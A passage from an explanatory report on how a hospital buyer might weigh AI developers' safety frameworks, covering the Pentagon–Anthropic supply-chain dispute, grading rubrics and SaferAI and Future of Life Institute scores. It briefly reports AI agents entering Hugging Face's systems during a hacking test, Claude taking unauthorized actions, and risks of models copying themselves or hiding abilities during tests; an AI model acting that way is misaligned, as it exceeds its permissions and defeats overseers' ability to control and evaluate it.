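If an agent harms somebody, the hospital may worry that it will have to pay for the developer's failings. There is less evidence for this risk than for loss of service. When an OpenAI agent allegedly entered the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test, a nonprofit sued OpenAI, which says the suit has no merit. The lawyer Ilia Kolochenko, quoted in SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, warned that such attacks could lead to criminal charges, but his warning, like the lawsuit, concerned AI vendors rather than their customers.

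Government suppliers face a more definite legal risk. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, explains that federal contractors certify that they comply with their contract terms. If a failure in their AI supply chain makes an important certification false, they can face claims under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. A software company selling the same assistant to a federal agency might face that risk, unlike a private hospital with no federal contract.

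The June export order raised a different legal question. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised customers, as well as developers, to consider whether they needed controls to establish the nationality of people using their AI. The developer's framework would not have answered that question.

### When a developer's caution costs its buyers access

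Some buyers have lost access because a developer insisted on limits. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* recounts that the Pentagon wanted Claude available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. After negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had Anthropic formally designated a supply chain risk on 3 March 2026. The department began removing Claude from its systems and barred contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the department.

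Anthropic challenged the government in two courts and got opposite results. In August a federal judge in California ruled that a supply chain risk designation under one law was "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one.

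ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the court's majority said the question depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to block military work the contract allowed. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, said that openly enforcing restrictions was not the kind of risk the law covers.

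The designation upheld in Washington was still in force in late November. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

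Anthropic's two limits concerned what customers could do with Claude, not capability thresholds, so the dispute is not strictly about a safety framework. But the majority's reasoning could apply to other restrictions developers build into their models, including safeguards that a framework requires. A buyer that works for the Pentagon has to treat those restrictions as a possible threat to its supply. The effect on a civilian hospital is much smaller, since the ruling does not even bar Anthropic's products from the federal government as a whole.

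A strict stopping commitment carries a similar risk, because a developer that honors it may withdraw a model its customers depend on. Developers have so far taken milder steps. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have slowed some releases and paused some training, but neither is stopping altogether. Pausing training delays an upgrade, whereas withdrawing a deployed model interrupts the service. The hospital should find out which of these the commitment covers and whether its assistant can run on an older model.

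A stricter framework does not always give the buyer better continuity. Self-interest gives the hospital good reason to read the framework, ask what would trigger a withdrawal and protect itself in the contract, but much less reason to award extra points to the strictest developer.

### What purchasing power can do

The main reason to award those points is to benefit the public. Careful testing costs money and can delay a release, while most of the benefit goes to people who are not customers. A developer that spends more on safety may therefore lose sales to one that spends less. If enough buyers prefer the careful developer, they offset part of that disadvantage and give its rivals a reason to copy it.

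Large buyers have changed markets this way before. Tillipman gives the example of Section 508, a law that requires American federal agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Vendors had to document that their products complied, and other public bodies and companies began to ask for the same documents. Many vendors found it cheaper to build one accessible product than to maintain separate federal and commercial versions. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes a similar argument about cybersecurity, where the American government helped make its framework a de facto standard worldwide by being a major customer.

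The hospital has far less leverage than the American government, though. As Tillipman points out, the government is the largest buyer, writes the rules and controls access to federal business, a combination no ordinary customer has. Suppose the hospital pays its software vendor $200,000 a year and a tenth of that reaches a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion. If the hospital went elsewhere, the developer would lose a millionth of its revenue. It would probably never learn why, because the lost sale would appear in the software vendor's accounts.

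This reply is right about a buyer who acts alone and gives no reasons, but it is weaker when buyers act together. A regional health service could put the same question in every tender, and the organisations behind shared questionnaires such as the SIG could add one that thousands of vendors would have to answer. Even a single hospital can tell a losing vendor that the developer's framework counted against its bid, which takes little effort and gives the vendor feedback to pass on to the developer.

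Customers can also use their purchasing power to discourage caution. The Pentagon used its position as a customer to penalise a developer for refusing certain uses. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court in October that the ruling could discourage other developers from adopting safeguards. Private buyers who value restraint may therefore be opposing one of the largest customers in the market, which makes their support more useful to a careful developer but less likely to determine the developer's decisions.

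For one hospital, the public argument justifies giving the framework a small weight in the scoring, enough to separate two otherwise close vendors. A government department or a purchasing group covering hundreds of hospitals has reason to give it more weight, because developers are likely to notice what such a large buyer rewards.

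## What maturity means and how outside graders have measured it

A hospital that gives a developer's safety framework even a small weight needs a way to score it. Maturity, meaning how complete, specific, well governed and checkable the framework is, is a better basis for the score than publication alone. If every published framework received full marks, a vague promise to test models "where appropriate" would score as high as a policy with measured thresholds and outside auditors.

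A complete framework covers the main severe risks and every stage of dealing with them, from finding a risk to checking the safeguards after release. A specific one describes thresholds and safeguards precisely enough for a reader to predict what the developer will do. A governed one states who makes decisions, who can object to them and who can overrule them. A checkable one gives outsiders enough evidence to tell whether the developer did what it promised.

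### What maturity does not measure

METR's comparison of the twelve published frameworks lists their common elements, such as a timetable for evaluations and a procedure for updates, but does not score how well each developer has worked them out. The comparison helps a buyer establish that a commitment exists, but a loose sentence about updates and a detailed procedure for them could look much the same on a checklist.

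Maturity also differs from strictness, which is how little risk a developer will accept. A developer could publish an exact, well-governed and regularly audited rule under which it accepts a 5% chance each year that its model will enable a billion-dollar cyberattack. That framework would be mature but alarmingly lenient, though a buyer could at least see the 5% and object to it. A framework that promises never to release a dangerous model is strict, but it is immature if it doesn't explain how the developer would recognise one.

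A developer can also comply with the law while having an immature framework. California's Senate Bill 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, but a vague framework can be easier to comply with because it makes few precise promises.

Buyers are most likely to confuse maturity with the safety of the model. The Future of Life Institute grades safety frameworks separately from "current harms", a domain that includes safety benchmarks, user privacy, serious incidents and military use. In July 2026, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai (the current name of Zhipu AI) each got a C- for current harms, although neither had published a framework. Meta, which had published one, got a D-. These grades are weak evidence about catastrophic risk, but they show that a company with a framework doesn't necessarily have better-behaved products than a company without one.

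It is also uncertain how much frameworks reduce catastrophic risk, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Outsiders have rarely assessed whether developers comply with their frameworks, partly because most frameworks are recent and little information is public. There are also no standardised external audits.

Two invented frameworks make the definition easier to apply. The first is forty pages long and covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape human control. Under it, the developer "may" add "appropriate" safeguards when a model shows "significant" dangerous ability. The second is two pages long and covers only cyberattacks. Its developer will run a named set of 50 hacking tests before each release and every three months afterwards. If a model passes more than ten, the developer will withhold it until hired attackers have spent 200 hours trying and failing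 to make it write a working exploit. The head of safety signs off the result, only the board can overrule that decision, and an outside laboratory publishes the findings.

The long framework is more complete, but the short one is more specific, better governed and easier to check. Anyone with the test results could tell whether the short framework's developer had kept its commitments, while two honest readers of the long one could disagree about whether its developer had made any. The short framework is mature on the one subject it covers, but a buyer worried about biological weapons would learn nothing from it, so neither framework is mature as a whole. A buyer who judged them by length would favor the weaker one on three of the four parts of the definition.

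### How the three instruments work

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed seven grading criteria when only four companies had published safety frameworks. The criteria fall into three categories. Effectiveness is whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it, adherence is whether the company will follow it, and assurance is whether outsiders can tell. Each criterion has two to four indicators, for a total of 21.

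| Category | Criterion | Indicators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effectiveness | Credibility | Causal pathways, empirical evidence, expert opinion |
| Effectiveness | Robustness | Safety margins, redundancies, stress testing, revisions |
| Adherence | Feasibility | Difficulty of the commitments, developer's competence, resources committed |
| Adherence | Compliance | Ownership, incentives, monitoring, oversight |
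| Adherence | Empowerment | Access to resources, autonomy |
| Assurance | Transparency | Clarity, comprehensiveness, rationales |
| Assurance | External scrutiny | Expert review, implementation audits |

An assessor grading credibility, for example, looks for a clear account of how the developer's threat models, tests and safeguards would together keep risk low, and then for evidence that the account is right. Expert agreement also counts, but less, because experts may share a bias. Robustness concerns what happens if part of that account is wrong. A developer might leave a safety margin by introducing safeguards before a model reaches the capability threshold, or use several safeguards so that the failure of one does not matter much. A comprehensive framework should be described in enough detail for an outsider to implement it, much as a scientist should be able to repeat a published experiment.

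Graders give each criterion a mark from A (gold standard) to F (substandard). They consider how far the framework satisfies the criterion, how much room for improvement remains and whether the effort matches the stakes.

Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to produce these grades:

- **Survey:** independent experts, ideally more than 20, grade each criterion and explain their grades, and the organisers report the averages.
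- **Delphi study:** experts complete the survey, read anonymous summaries of one another's reasons, discuss them at a workshop and then revise their grades. This exposes them to new arguments, but some may simply move towards the most prominent expert in the room.
- **Audit:** independent assessors read confidential documents, interview staff and may watch safety tests. Audits take longer and depend on the developer's cooperation.

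The choice of method matters because a framework's text contains little evidence on some of the criteria. Alaga and colleagues consider audits particularly useful for four of the seven: credibility, feasibility, compliance and empowerment. A hospital reading a framework on a website can judge whether the commitments are clear, but hardly whether the safety team has enough staff and can work without interference from the product team.

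The paper grades only hypothetical frameworks and advises against combining the seven grades into one. It gives the example of a framework with an F for credibility and robustness and an A for everything else. On the usual four-point scale that averages 2.9, about a B, even though nobody has good reason to think the framework would work. The paper suggests that a grader who needs a total could multiply the scores for effectiveness, adherence and assurance, so that a zero in any category makes the total zero. The formula also gives each category a weight, but because the scores are multiplied, the weights change every framework's total by the same factor and don't affect the ranking. To make effectiveness count for more, a grader would have to square its score or raise it to some other power.

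SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, has scored companies' actual frameworks. Its first rating system marked companies out of 5, and *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* reported that all of them were far from the "strong" grade, which began above 4. That edition considered everything a company had published, but in the current one Stelling and colleagues score only the frameworks. They argue that a research paper or a report on one model may describe something a company did once, while a framework commits the company to keep doing it. They also wanted to avoid favouring large companies that publish more.

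The version of March 2026 has 65 criteria, which Stelling and colleagues derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria belong to four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- **Risk identification:** how the developer classifies known risks, looks for unknown ones and works out how each could lead to harm.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** how much risk the developer will accept, and how it turns that limit into capability thresholds and safeguard thresholds.
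- **Risk treatment:** which safeguards the developer will use, and how it will check that they work and continue to work.
- **Risk governance:** who makes decisions, who challenges and audits them, and what the developer tells outsiders.

Each criterion has a checklist, and graders choose one of seven scores. A framework gets 0% if it does not mention the subject, 10% if it barely acknowledges it, 25% for partial treatment, 50% for moderate treatment with important gaps, 75% for substantial detail, 90% for comprehensive detail and 100% for the highest possible standard. The steps are smaller near the ends because Stelling and colleagues think it takes more precision to distinguish no mention from a slight one. A firm promise such as "we will" scores higher than a discretionary one such as "we may consider".

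The criteria carry different weights within each dimension. In risk identification, known risks count for 40%, unknown risks for 20% and the modelling of risks for 40%. OpenAI's scores of 63%, 0% and 18% on these parts therefore combine like this:

0.4 × 63 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 18 ≈ 32%

One researcher initially scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all 780 scores, covering 65 criteria for each of twelve developers. The published results include the passages behind each score, the reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a buyer who thinks a score is wrong can check the text it was based on.

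The two invented frameworks could get almost the same total percentage despite having opposite faults. Suppose all 65 criteria had equal weight. The long, vague framework might get 25% on 60 of them and nothing on the other five, for a total of 23%. The short, exact one might get 90% on 15 criteria and nothing on the other 50, for a total of 21%. A buyer therefore needs to look at the scores on individual criteria.

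Under these criteria, developers get credit for making a commitment regardless of its quality, so in this respect the scores measure maturity but not strictness. A developer can score well for defining capability thresholds even if it sets them too high to catch a dangerous model in time, or for promising an outside audit even if it then chooses an auditor with too little expertise.

The Future of Life Institute relies on a panel of experts for grading instead of a fixed formula. Its Summer 2026 index has 37 indicators in six domains, one of which is safety frameworks. The four indicators in that domain have the same names as SaferAI's four dimensions because the Institute adopted SaferAI's structure. SaferAI also supplied the evidence it used for its own assessment, but left the grading to the panel.

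The panel has seven members, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger and the governance researcher Robert Trager. Each grades only the domains that suit their expertise. Each reviewer reads the evidence on a company, decides how much each indicator should count, and gives one letter grade per domain. The Institute converts the grades to numbers and averages them. It tells reviewers to apply absolute standards, so a company does not earn a good grade just by doing better than its competitors.

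The reviewers had public documents up to the cut-off of 3 June 2026 and survey answers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. They also had summaries of relevant laws in China, Europe and American states, but only as background. A company could not earn a particular grade just by meeting its legal duties.

### What the graders found

SaferAI's scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. No developer reaches 50% in any dimension. The figures below come from the main results table in Stelling and colleagues' paper, and a few differ slightly from those in its text.

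| Developer | Risk identification | Risk analysis | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% | 18% |
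| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% | 51% |

Stelling and colleagues deliberately compare a field a few years old with industries that have managed dangerous technology for decades, and they describe their standard as aspirational. They defend the comparison by arguing that regulators, investors and the public may expect a similar level of protection from AI developers. On this view, a low score such as 34% means that the framework as written probably describes inadequate risk management, not that its developer has done worse than others could.

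The peer ceiling gives a better idea of what is achievable now. Stelling and colleagues calculate it by taking the best score any developer has on each criterion and combining those scores with the usual weights. A developer that adopted the best-scoring provisions for every criterion would get 51%, almost three times the median. On 24 of the 65 criteria, a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI has the top score.

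Those 24 scores have two possible explanations. The leading developers may have neglected good ideas from smaller rivals, or companies with less capable models may find it easy to publish ambitious promises because they do not expect to have to carry them out soon. Stelling and colleagues leave both possibilities open and do not claim that a practice that suits one company would suit another.

The gap between the median and the ceiling is widest in governance, at 55 percentage points. Developers could copy the risk committees and internal auditors that banks and nuclear operators have long had. In risk analysis the gap is only 11 points, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that the methods developers need may not exist yet.

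However, the 28% ceiling for risk analysis looks too low. It equals OpenAI's own score, but combining the best provisions from all twelve developers should produce a higher one. In the appendix, the best provisions score 23% for setting a risk tolerance, which carries 35% of the weight, and 48% for putting it into practice, which carries 65%. The weighted average is about 39%. Using that figure would raise the overall peer ceiling from 51% to about 54% and double the gap in risk analysis to 22 points. That gap would still be the smallest of the four, but developers would have more to learn from one another than the published figure suggests.

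Two of the top three scores need a further caution. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, which predates what GovAI describes as a substantial update in February 2026. Stelling and colleagues gave version 2.2 credit for a commitment to pause if adequate safeguards were not ready in time, but the update removed that commitment. A buyer therefore cannot assume that the current policy would get the same score.

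G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, came third with a framework that SaferAI had helped to write, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. A framework drafted with SaferAI's advice would naturally contain the things SaferAI looks for, so G42 could have scored well without generous marking. Still, its score is weaker evidence than one from graders who had no part in the drafting.

The Future of Life Institute's panel gave no framework more than a B-:

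| Company | Grade for safety frameworks |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| Meta | C- |
| xAI | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- |
| Z.ai | D- |
| DeepSeek | F |
| Mistral | F |

The panel graded Anthropic after the February rewrite. Reviewers thought its framework was the most detailed they saw, but one judged that the company's retreat from its pause commitment had damaged safety frameworks generally. The grade does not cover version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which came out five weeks after the Institute stopped collecting evidence.

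Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai received D- grades even though neither has published a framework. The Institute says reviewers gave them some credit for signing safety commitments and having dedicated safety teams. xAI, which did have a framework, scored only one step higher. A hospital that excludes vendors without a framework should therefore check that the document exists rather than rely on a passing grade in the index.

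### How easily the ranks change

Procurement staff like rankings because they settle arguments. SaferAI's ranking will not bear much weight, as the fourth and fifth places show. With equal weights, Meta's scores of 23, 27, 20 and 15 average 21.25, and Google DeepMind's 22, 21, 27 and 11 average 20.25. Now suppose the hospital cares most about safeguards and doubles the weight of risk treatment, the third figure:

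Meta: (23 + 27 + 2 × 20 + 15) ÷ 5 = 21.0

Google DeepMind: (22 + 21 + 2 × 27 + 11) ÷ 5 = 21.6

Google DeepMind moves ahead once the hospital counts risk treatment for a little over 34% of the total instead of 25%. Neither company has changed its framework, and a reasonable person could choose either weight.

First place is just as sensitive to the weights. If the hospital doubles the weight of risk identification instead, OpenAI leads Anthropic, 33.0 to 32.6. Without the governance dimension, G42 would fall from third to fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind.

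A judgement on a single criterion can also change the order. Anthropic got 50% for how well its framework covers the risks known from research, a criterion that carries 5% of the total. If the graders had rated the subject "partially" rather than "moderately" addressed, Anthropic would have received 25%, and its overall score would have dropped by 1.25 points, more than its lead over OpenAI, which is one point before rounding.

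Differences of this size even occur between tables in the same paper. For risk analysis, the main results give OpenAI 28% and Meta 27%, but the appendix gives them 25% and 30%. A buyer has no good reason to treat a gap of two or three points as a real difference between companies.

Larger gaps are more dependable. OpenAI outscores nine of the other eleven developers in all four dimensions, so it would rank above those nine however the dimensions were weighted. Only Anthropic and G42 beat it in any dimension. A buyer could reasonably put Anthropic and OpenAI in a top group, put Magic, Naver and Cohere in a bottom group, and treat the other seven as roughly level until it has read their frameworks.

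### Why the scorecards disagree

Scorecards with similar names often grade different things. AI Lab Watch, a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to SaferAI's focus on written commitments. Meta's framework was more explicit about how risks could lead to harm and about monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind's relied more on phrases that left room for discretion. AI Lab Watch also considered safety research and reports on individual models. SaferAI's comparison is more useful to a buyer who wants to know what a developer has promised, but a buyer who wants a broader picture of the company has reason to look at AI Lab Watch too.

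A company's percentage score depends at least as much on the standard used as on the company. Before the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence compared companies' policies with 42 emerging AI practices that the British government had proposed, and found that no company met more than 82% of them. SaferAI's highest score is 34%, but it compares companies with aviation and nuclear power, so the lower figure does not mean that companies have become less careful since 2023. The Leverhulme researchers also published their spreadsheet so readers could enter their own scores and see how the totals changed.

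Scores can change between editions even when the frameworks do not. On SaferAI's criteria, Meta scored 33% for risk identification and OpenAI 27% in July 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025). In the March 2026 version, Meta scored 23% and OpenAI 32%. Yet Stelling and colleagues report that only xAI and Google DeepMind updated their frameworks during the analysis.

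Changes to the criteria may explain part of this. For the next dimension, the July 2025 sheet, the Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), has a criterion requiring developers to have at least described their risk tolerance for "most" risks, which the later version changes to "all" risks. Meta's score for that dimension fell from 36% to 27%, and OpenAI's from 34% to 28%. Governance scores were steadier. The Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists Anthropic at 48% and Meta at 15%, and both scores differ by no more than a point in the later version.

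Despite this, Meta's overall score barely changed, going from 22% in July 2025, according to MLex's *AI companies’ risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025), to 21% in the later version. Since two of the four dimensions fell by nine or ten points and governance stayed level, risk treatment must have risen by roughly 15. Stelling and colleagues say they keep their method fixed so that readers can follow companies over time. A buyer who tracks companies this way should compare the wording of the criteria as well as the scores.

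More detailed criteria can reduce disagreement between graders only so far, because some of it comes down to judgement. Alaga and colleagues accept that graders will differ over ideas such as robustness, especially in the middle of the A to F scale. They left their criteria fairly abstract partly because nobody yet knows exactly what a good framework contains. SaferAI's checklists leave less room for interpretation, but Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable graders could still disagree about whether an ambiguous passage satisfies an item. Stelling's team revised their scores until few disagreements remained, and the Future of Life Institute keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential. In both cases, a buyer sees only the agreed or averaged result and cannot tell how much the graders disagreed.

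Mistral has also objected, telling the news agency AFP that the Institute's method does not suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral develops open models, which anyone can download and modify. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, replied that the Institute had contacted Mistral many times but got no answer to its survey.

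Mistral's objection is fair for some safeguards, such as monitoring, because a developer cannot monitor or withdraw a model that people run on their own computers. But the decision to release such a model matters more because nobody can reverse it, and Mistral could still publish its capability thresholds and name the people who make it. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also produce open models, and the panel graded both slightly higher. The objection might justify Mistral losing fewer marks, but it doesn't justify having no framework.

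SaferAI and the Institute agree that Anthropic and OpenAI have the strongest frameworks among the companies they both cover. That agreement would be more persuasive if the two had worked separately. The Institute's reviewers reached their own grades, but they used SaferAI's categories and drew on its evidence, so both assessments could easily miss anything SaferAI didn't look for.

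## Judging the commitments: risk limits, capability thresholds, safeguards and stopping

A buyer who does not want to rely on anyone else's grades can read a framework's commitments directly. It helps to know the order in which a developer should make these commitments, because they depend on one another. A developer needs to decide how much risk it will accept before it can choose a capability threshold in a principled way, and the threshold achieves little unless the developer has also said what must happen when a model crosses it.

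The complete framework that Stelling and colleagues describe amounts to six steps:

1. Identify the ways a model could cause severe harm, including ways nobody has listed before.
2. State a risk tolerance as a probability and a severity of harm.
3. Set capability thresholds, which are measurable signs that a model needs more protection.
4. Pair each capability threshold with a safeguard threshold.
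5. Argue from evidence that a developer who keeps to the pair stays within the tolerance.
6. Stop development or deployment if the safeguards fall short.

### The rule that pairs capabilities with safeguards

Steps 3 to 6 can be written as a formal rule. Take one kind of harm, such as a cyberattack that costs at least $1 billion, and define these quantities:

- **C** is the model's measured capability, such as the number of hacking tests it passes.
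- **c₁, c₂** and so on are the capability thresholds, from lowest to highest.
- **S** is the measured strength of the safeguards, such as the share of harmful requests they block.
- **s₁, s₂** and so on are the safeguard thresholds, one for each capability threshold.
- **R(C, S)** is the remaining risk, meaning the yearly probability of the harm given that capability and those safeguards.
- **T** is the tolerance, the highest yearly probability of the harm that the developer will accept.

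The rule for each pair i is then:

If C ≥ cᵢ, then S must be at least sᵢ. If it is not, development or deployment stops until it is.

Stelling and colleagues call C a key risk indicator and S a key control indicator. Anyone who has both measurements can check whether a developer followed the rule. Whether the rule keeps people safe is a separate matter, because that depends on R staying at or below T. Risk rises with capability and falls as safeguards get stronger. The most dangerous model that the first pair permits is therefore one just short of the second capability threshold, with safeguards that only just pass. So the developer has to show that:

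R(c₂, s₁) ≤ T

This means that models above the highest threshold can keep getting more capable without triggering any stronger requirement. The European Union's code of practice, which METR quotes, has signatories define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no such tier left for cybersecurity, because Astra met Critical, the higher of the framework's two thresholds. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework to reflect the capabilities of future models.

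Some invented figures show how a tolerance determines a safeguard threshold. Suppose a developer accepts a 0.1% chance each year that its model enables a billion-dollar cyberattack. Its analysts expect 20 capable groups a year to try, and think that a group which gets past the safeguards has a 5% chance of carrying out the attack. If each group has a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards, the yearly risk is about:

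20 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.01, or 1%

That is ten times the tolerance, so the safeguards would have to cut each group's chance to 0.1%. In practice, the number of groups and the 5% would be educated guesses. But an outsider could see which guesses the safeguard threshold depends on and dispute them, which is impossible if the developer has not stated a tolerance.

### Finding the risks

Nine of the twelve developers that Stelling and colleagues scored cover between two and four kinds of risk, and most do not explain their choice. OpenAI does best on known risks. It divides the dangers of autonomous models into separate subjects, such as a model copying itself to other computers or hiding its abilities during tests. Cohere does explain why it leaves out autonomous models. It considers studies of the danger methodologically immature, though a buyer may disagree.

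A stronger framework explains how each danger could lead to actual harm, because just listing "cybersecurity" as a risk gives testers little idea what to look for. Meta's scored framework described a fully automated break-in to a company network that had every security update and required multi-factor authentication. As an example of the ability a model would need, it listed solving complex hacking challenges as reliably as a professional. xAI set out five steps in making a biological or chemical weapon with AI's help.

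Cohere, which came last overall, has the clearest process for deciding which risks matter most. It rates the likelihood and severity of harms from low to very high. But no developer publishes such ratings for scenarios as specific as Meta's.

The largest gap is in looking for risks that nobody has listed yet, where all twelve developers scored between 0% and 10%. Amazon and G42 suggest that red-teaming (having people attack a model to find its weaknesses) might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks", but none of them commits to an open-ended search. Meta came closest with plans for periodic workshops on new threats, though it did not say how often it would hold them.

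The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 shows what a search like this might find. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents involved were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. OpenAI already tracked cybersecurity as a risk, but it had mainly monitored internal deployments and major training runs, not every run in which a model could use tools. If someone had been responsible for asking how the tests themselves could cause harm, OpenAI might have noticed the gap earlier.

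Developers explain their choices better in newer frameworks, but this gap remains. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy requires regular Risk Reports that include the criteria for deciding which catastrophic risks to assess, but it does not require a search for unlisted ones. Google DeepMind (2025) mentions "systematic risk identification" in describing version 3.0 of its framework, but a developer could do that by working systematically through an existing list.

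### Stating how much risk is acceptable

OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The framework that xAI published in August 2025 used a lower threshold: more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack. Google DeepMind refers only to a "heightened risk of severe harm", without defining either part of the phrase. A buyer can see that xAI's threshold covered much smaller disasters than OpenAI's, but can't compare either with Google DeepMind's.

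None of these definitions is a complete tolerance, because none includes a probability. OpenAI could accept a one-in-a-million or a one-in-ten chance of severe harm each year without contradicting its definition. Stelling and colleagues found that no developer stated its tolerance as a probability and a severity. Meta scored highest on setting a tolerance, with 22%, mainly because it described the catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent. No developer documented a process for choosing its tolerance, and almost none mentioned seeking outside guidance.

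A developer that states no risk tolerance still accepts some level of risk whenever it decides its safeguards are good enough. Stelling and colleagues argue that outsiders find it hard to question this level when it is unstated. An explicit limit would also make any later weakening visible, since a change from 0.1% to 1% is much easier to notice than a new interpretation of "acceptable".

Anthropic's Risk Reports go further than anything in the version that Stelling and colleagues scored. For each threat, Anthropic must analyse the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The reports may well include probabilities. But Anthropic has not set a limit in advance, so if its estimate of the benefits grows, it could accept a risk that it would have rejected in an earlier report. Google DeepMind likewise describes "explicit determinations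 of risk acceptability", which are decisions about particular models and need not follow a fixed limit.

### Capability thresholds that two readers would apply in the same way

OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement is one of the few that include numbers. A model reaches the threshold if it causes an improvement as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, and this pace continues for several months. People would know what to measure, though they could disagree about what counts as an equal improvement.

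Microsoft's thresholds for weapons of mass destruction are harder to apply. A model reaches the medium level if it gives "some assistance" to an expert developing a known threat, and the high level if it gives someone with a science education "a meaningful uplift" in developing and delivering one. Two testers could see the same results and disagree about whether the help was meaningful. Eight of the twelve developers scored 10% or less for numerical capability thresholds.

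Anthropic has since added more detail to its threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost "within a factor of 5" of competitive, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. In Anthropic's example, if progress normally multiplies effective scale by 9 in a year, progress at double speed would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9) in a year.

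A number alone does not make a threshold clear. In February 2026, Anthropic described the same threshold as compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could also mean doubling researchers' productivity, which would not necessarily double the speed of progress. Anthropic corrected the wording in April.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's clearest numerical thresholds both concern AI research, which they can observe inside their own companies. They cannot let people build biological weapons to find out how much a model helps. Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons still depends on whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute recommended that Anthropic adopt quantitative thresholds and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta make theirs measurable. Numerical thresholds are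 still scarce, although they are less rare in Anthropic's current policy than in the version that was scored.

Even a good threshold fails if nobody tests the model in time. Naver, which scored 10% overall, got 90% on testing frequency for promising to evaluate its models every three months or whenever their performance increases sixfold. Seven developers scored 10% or less on this criterion. Anthropic scored 100% for a policy it has since replaced. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. A buyer can check the dates of the reports, but Anthropic decides what counts as significantly more capable.

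### Safeguard thresholds and lists of safeguards

Developers need one set of safeguards to prevent theft of the model and another to prevent misuse by its customers. G42 has the best-scoring clause on theft, under which a model should be secure enough to make it "highly unlikely" that criminals, terrorists or state-sponsored attackers could obtain the weights. Google DeepMind pairs its capability thresholds with security levels from the research organisation RAND, and explains why each model would need that level. OpenAI scored 10% because it does not state how much protection against theft would be enough.

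A safety framework still needs a threshold even if it lists its safeguards in detail. Amazon spends nearly three pages on its security measures and specifies its encryption standards, which earned it the top score for describing them. xAI scored zero because it said only that it had "appropriate information security standards". Amazon's list is far more useful, but a buyer also needs to know which attackers those measures should be able to stop.

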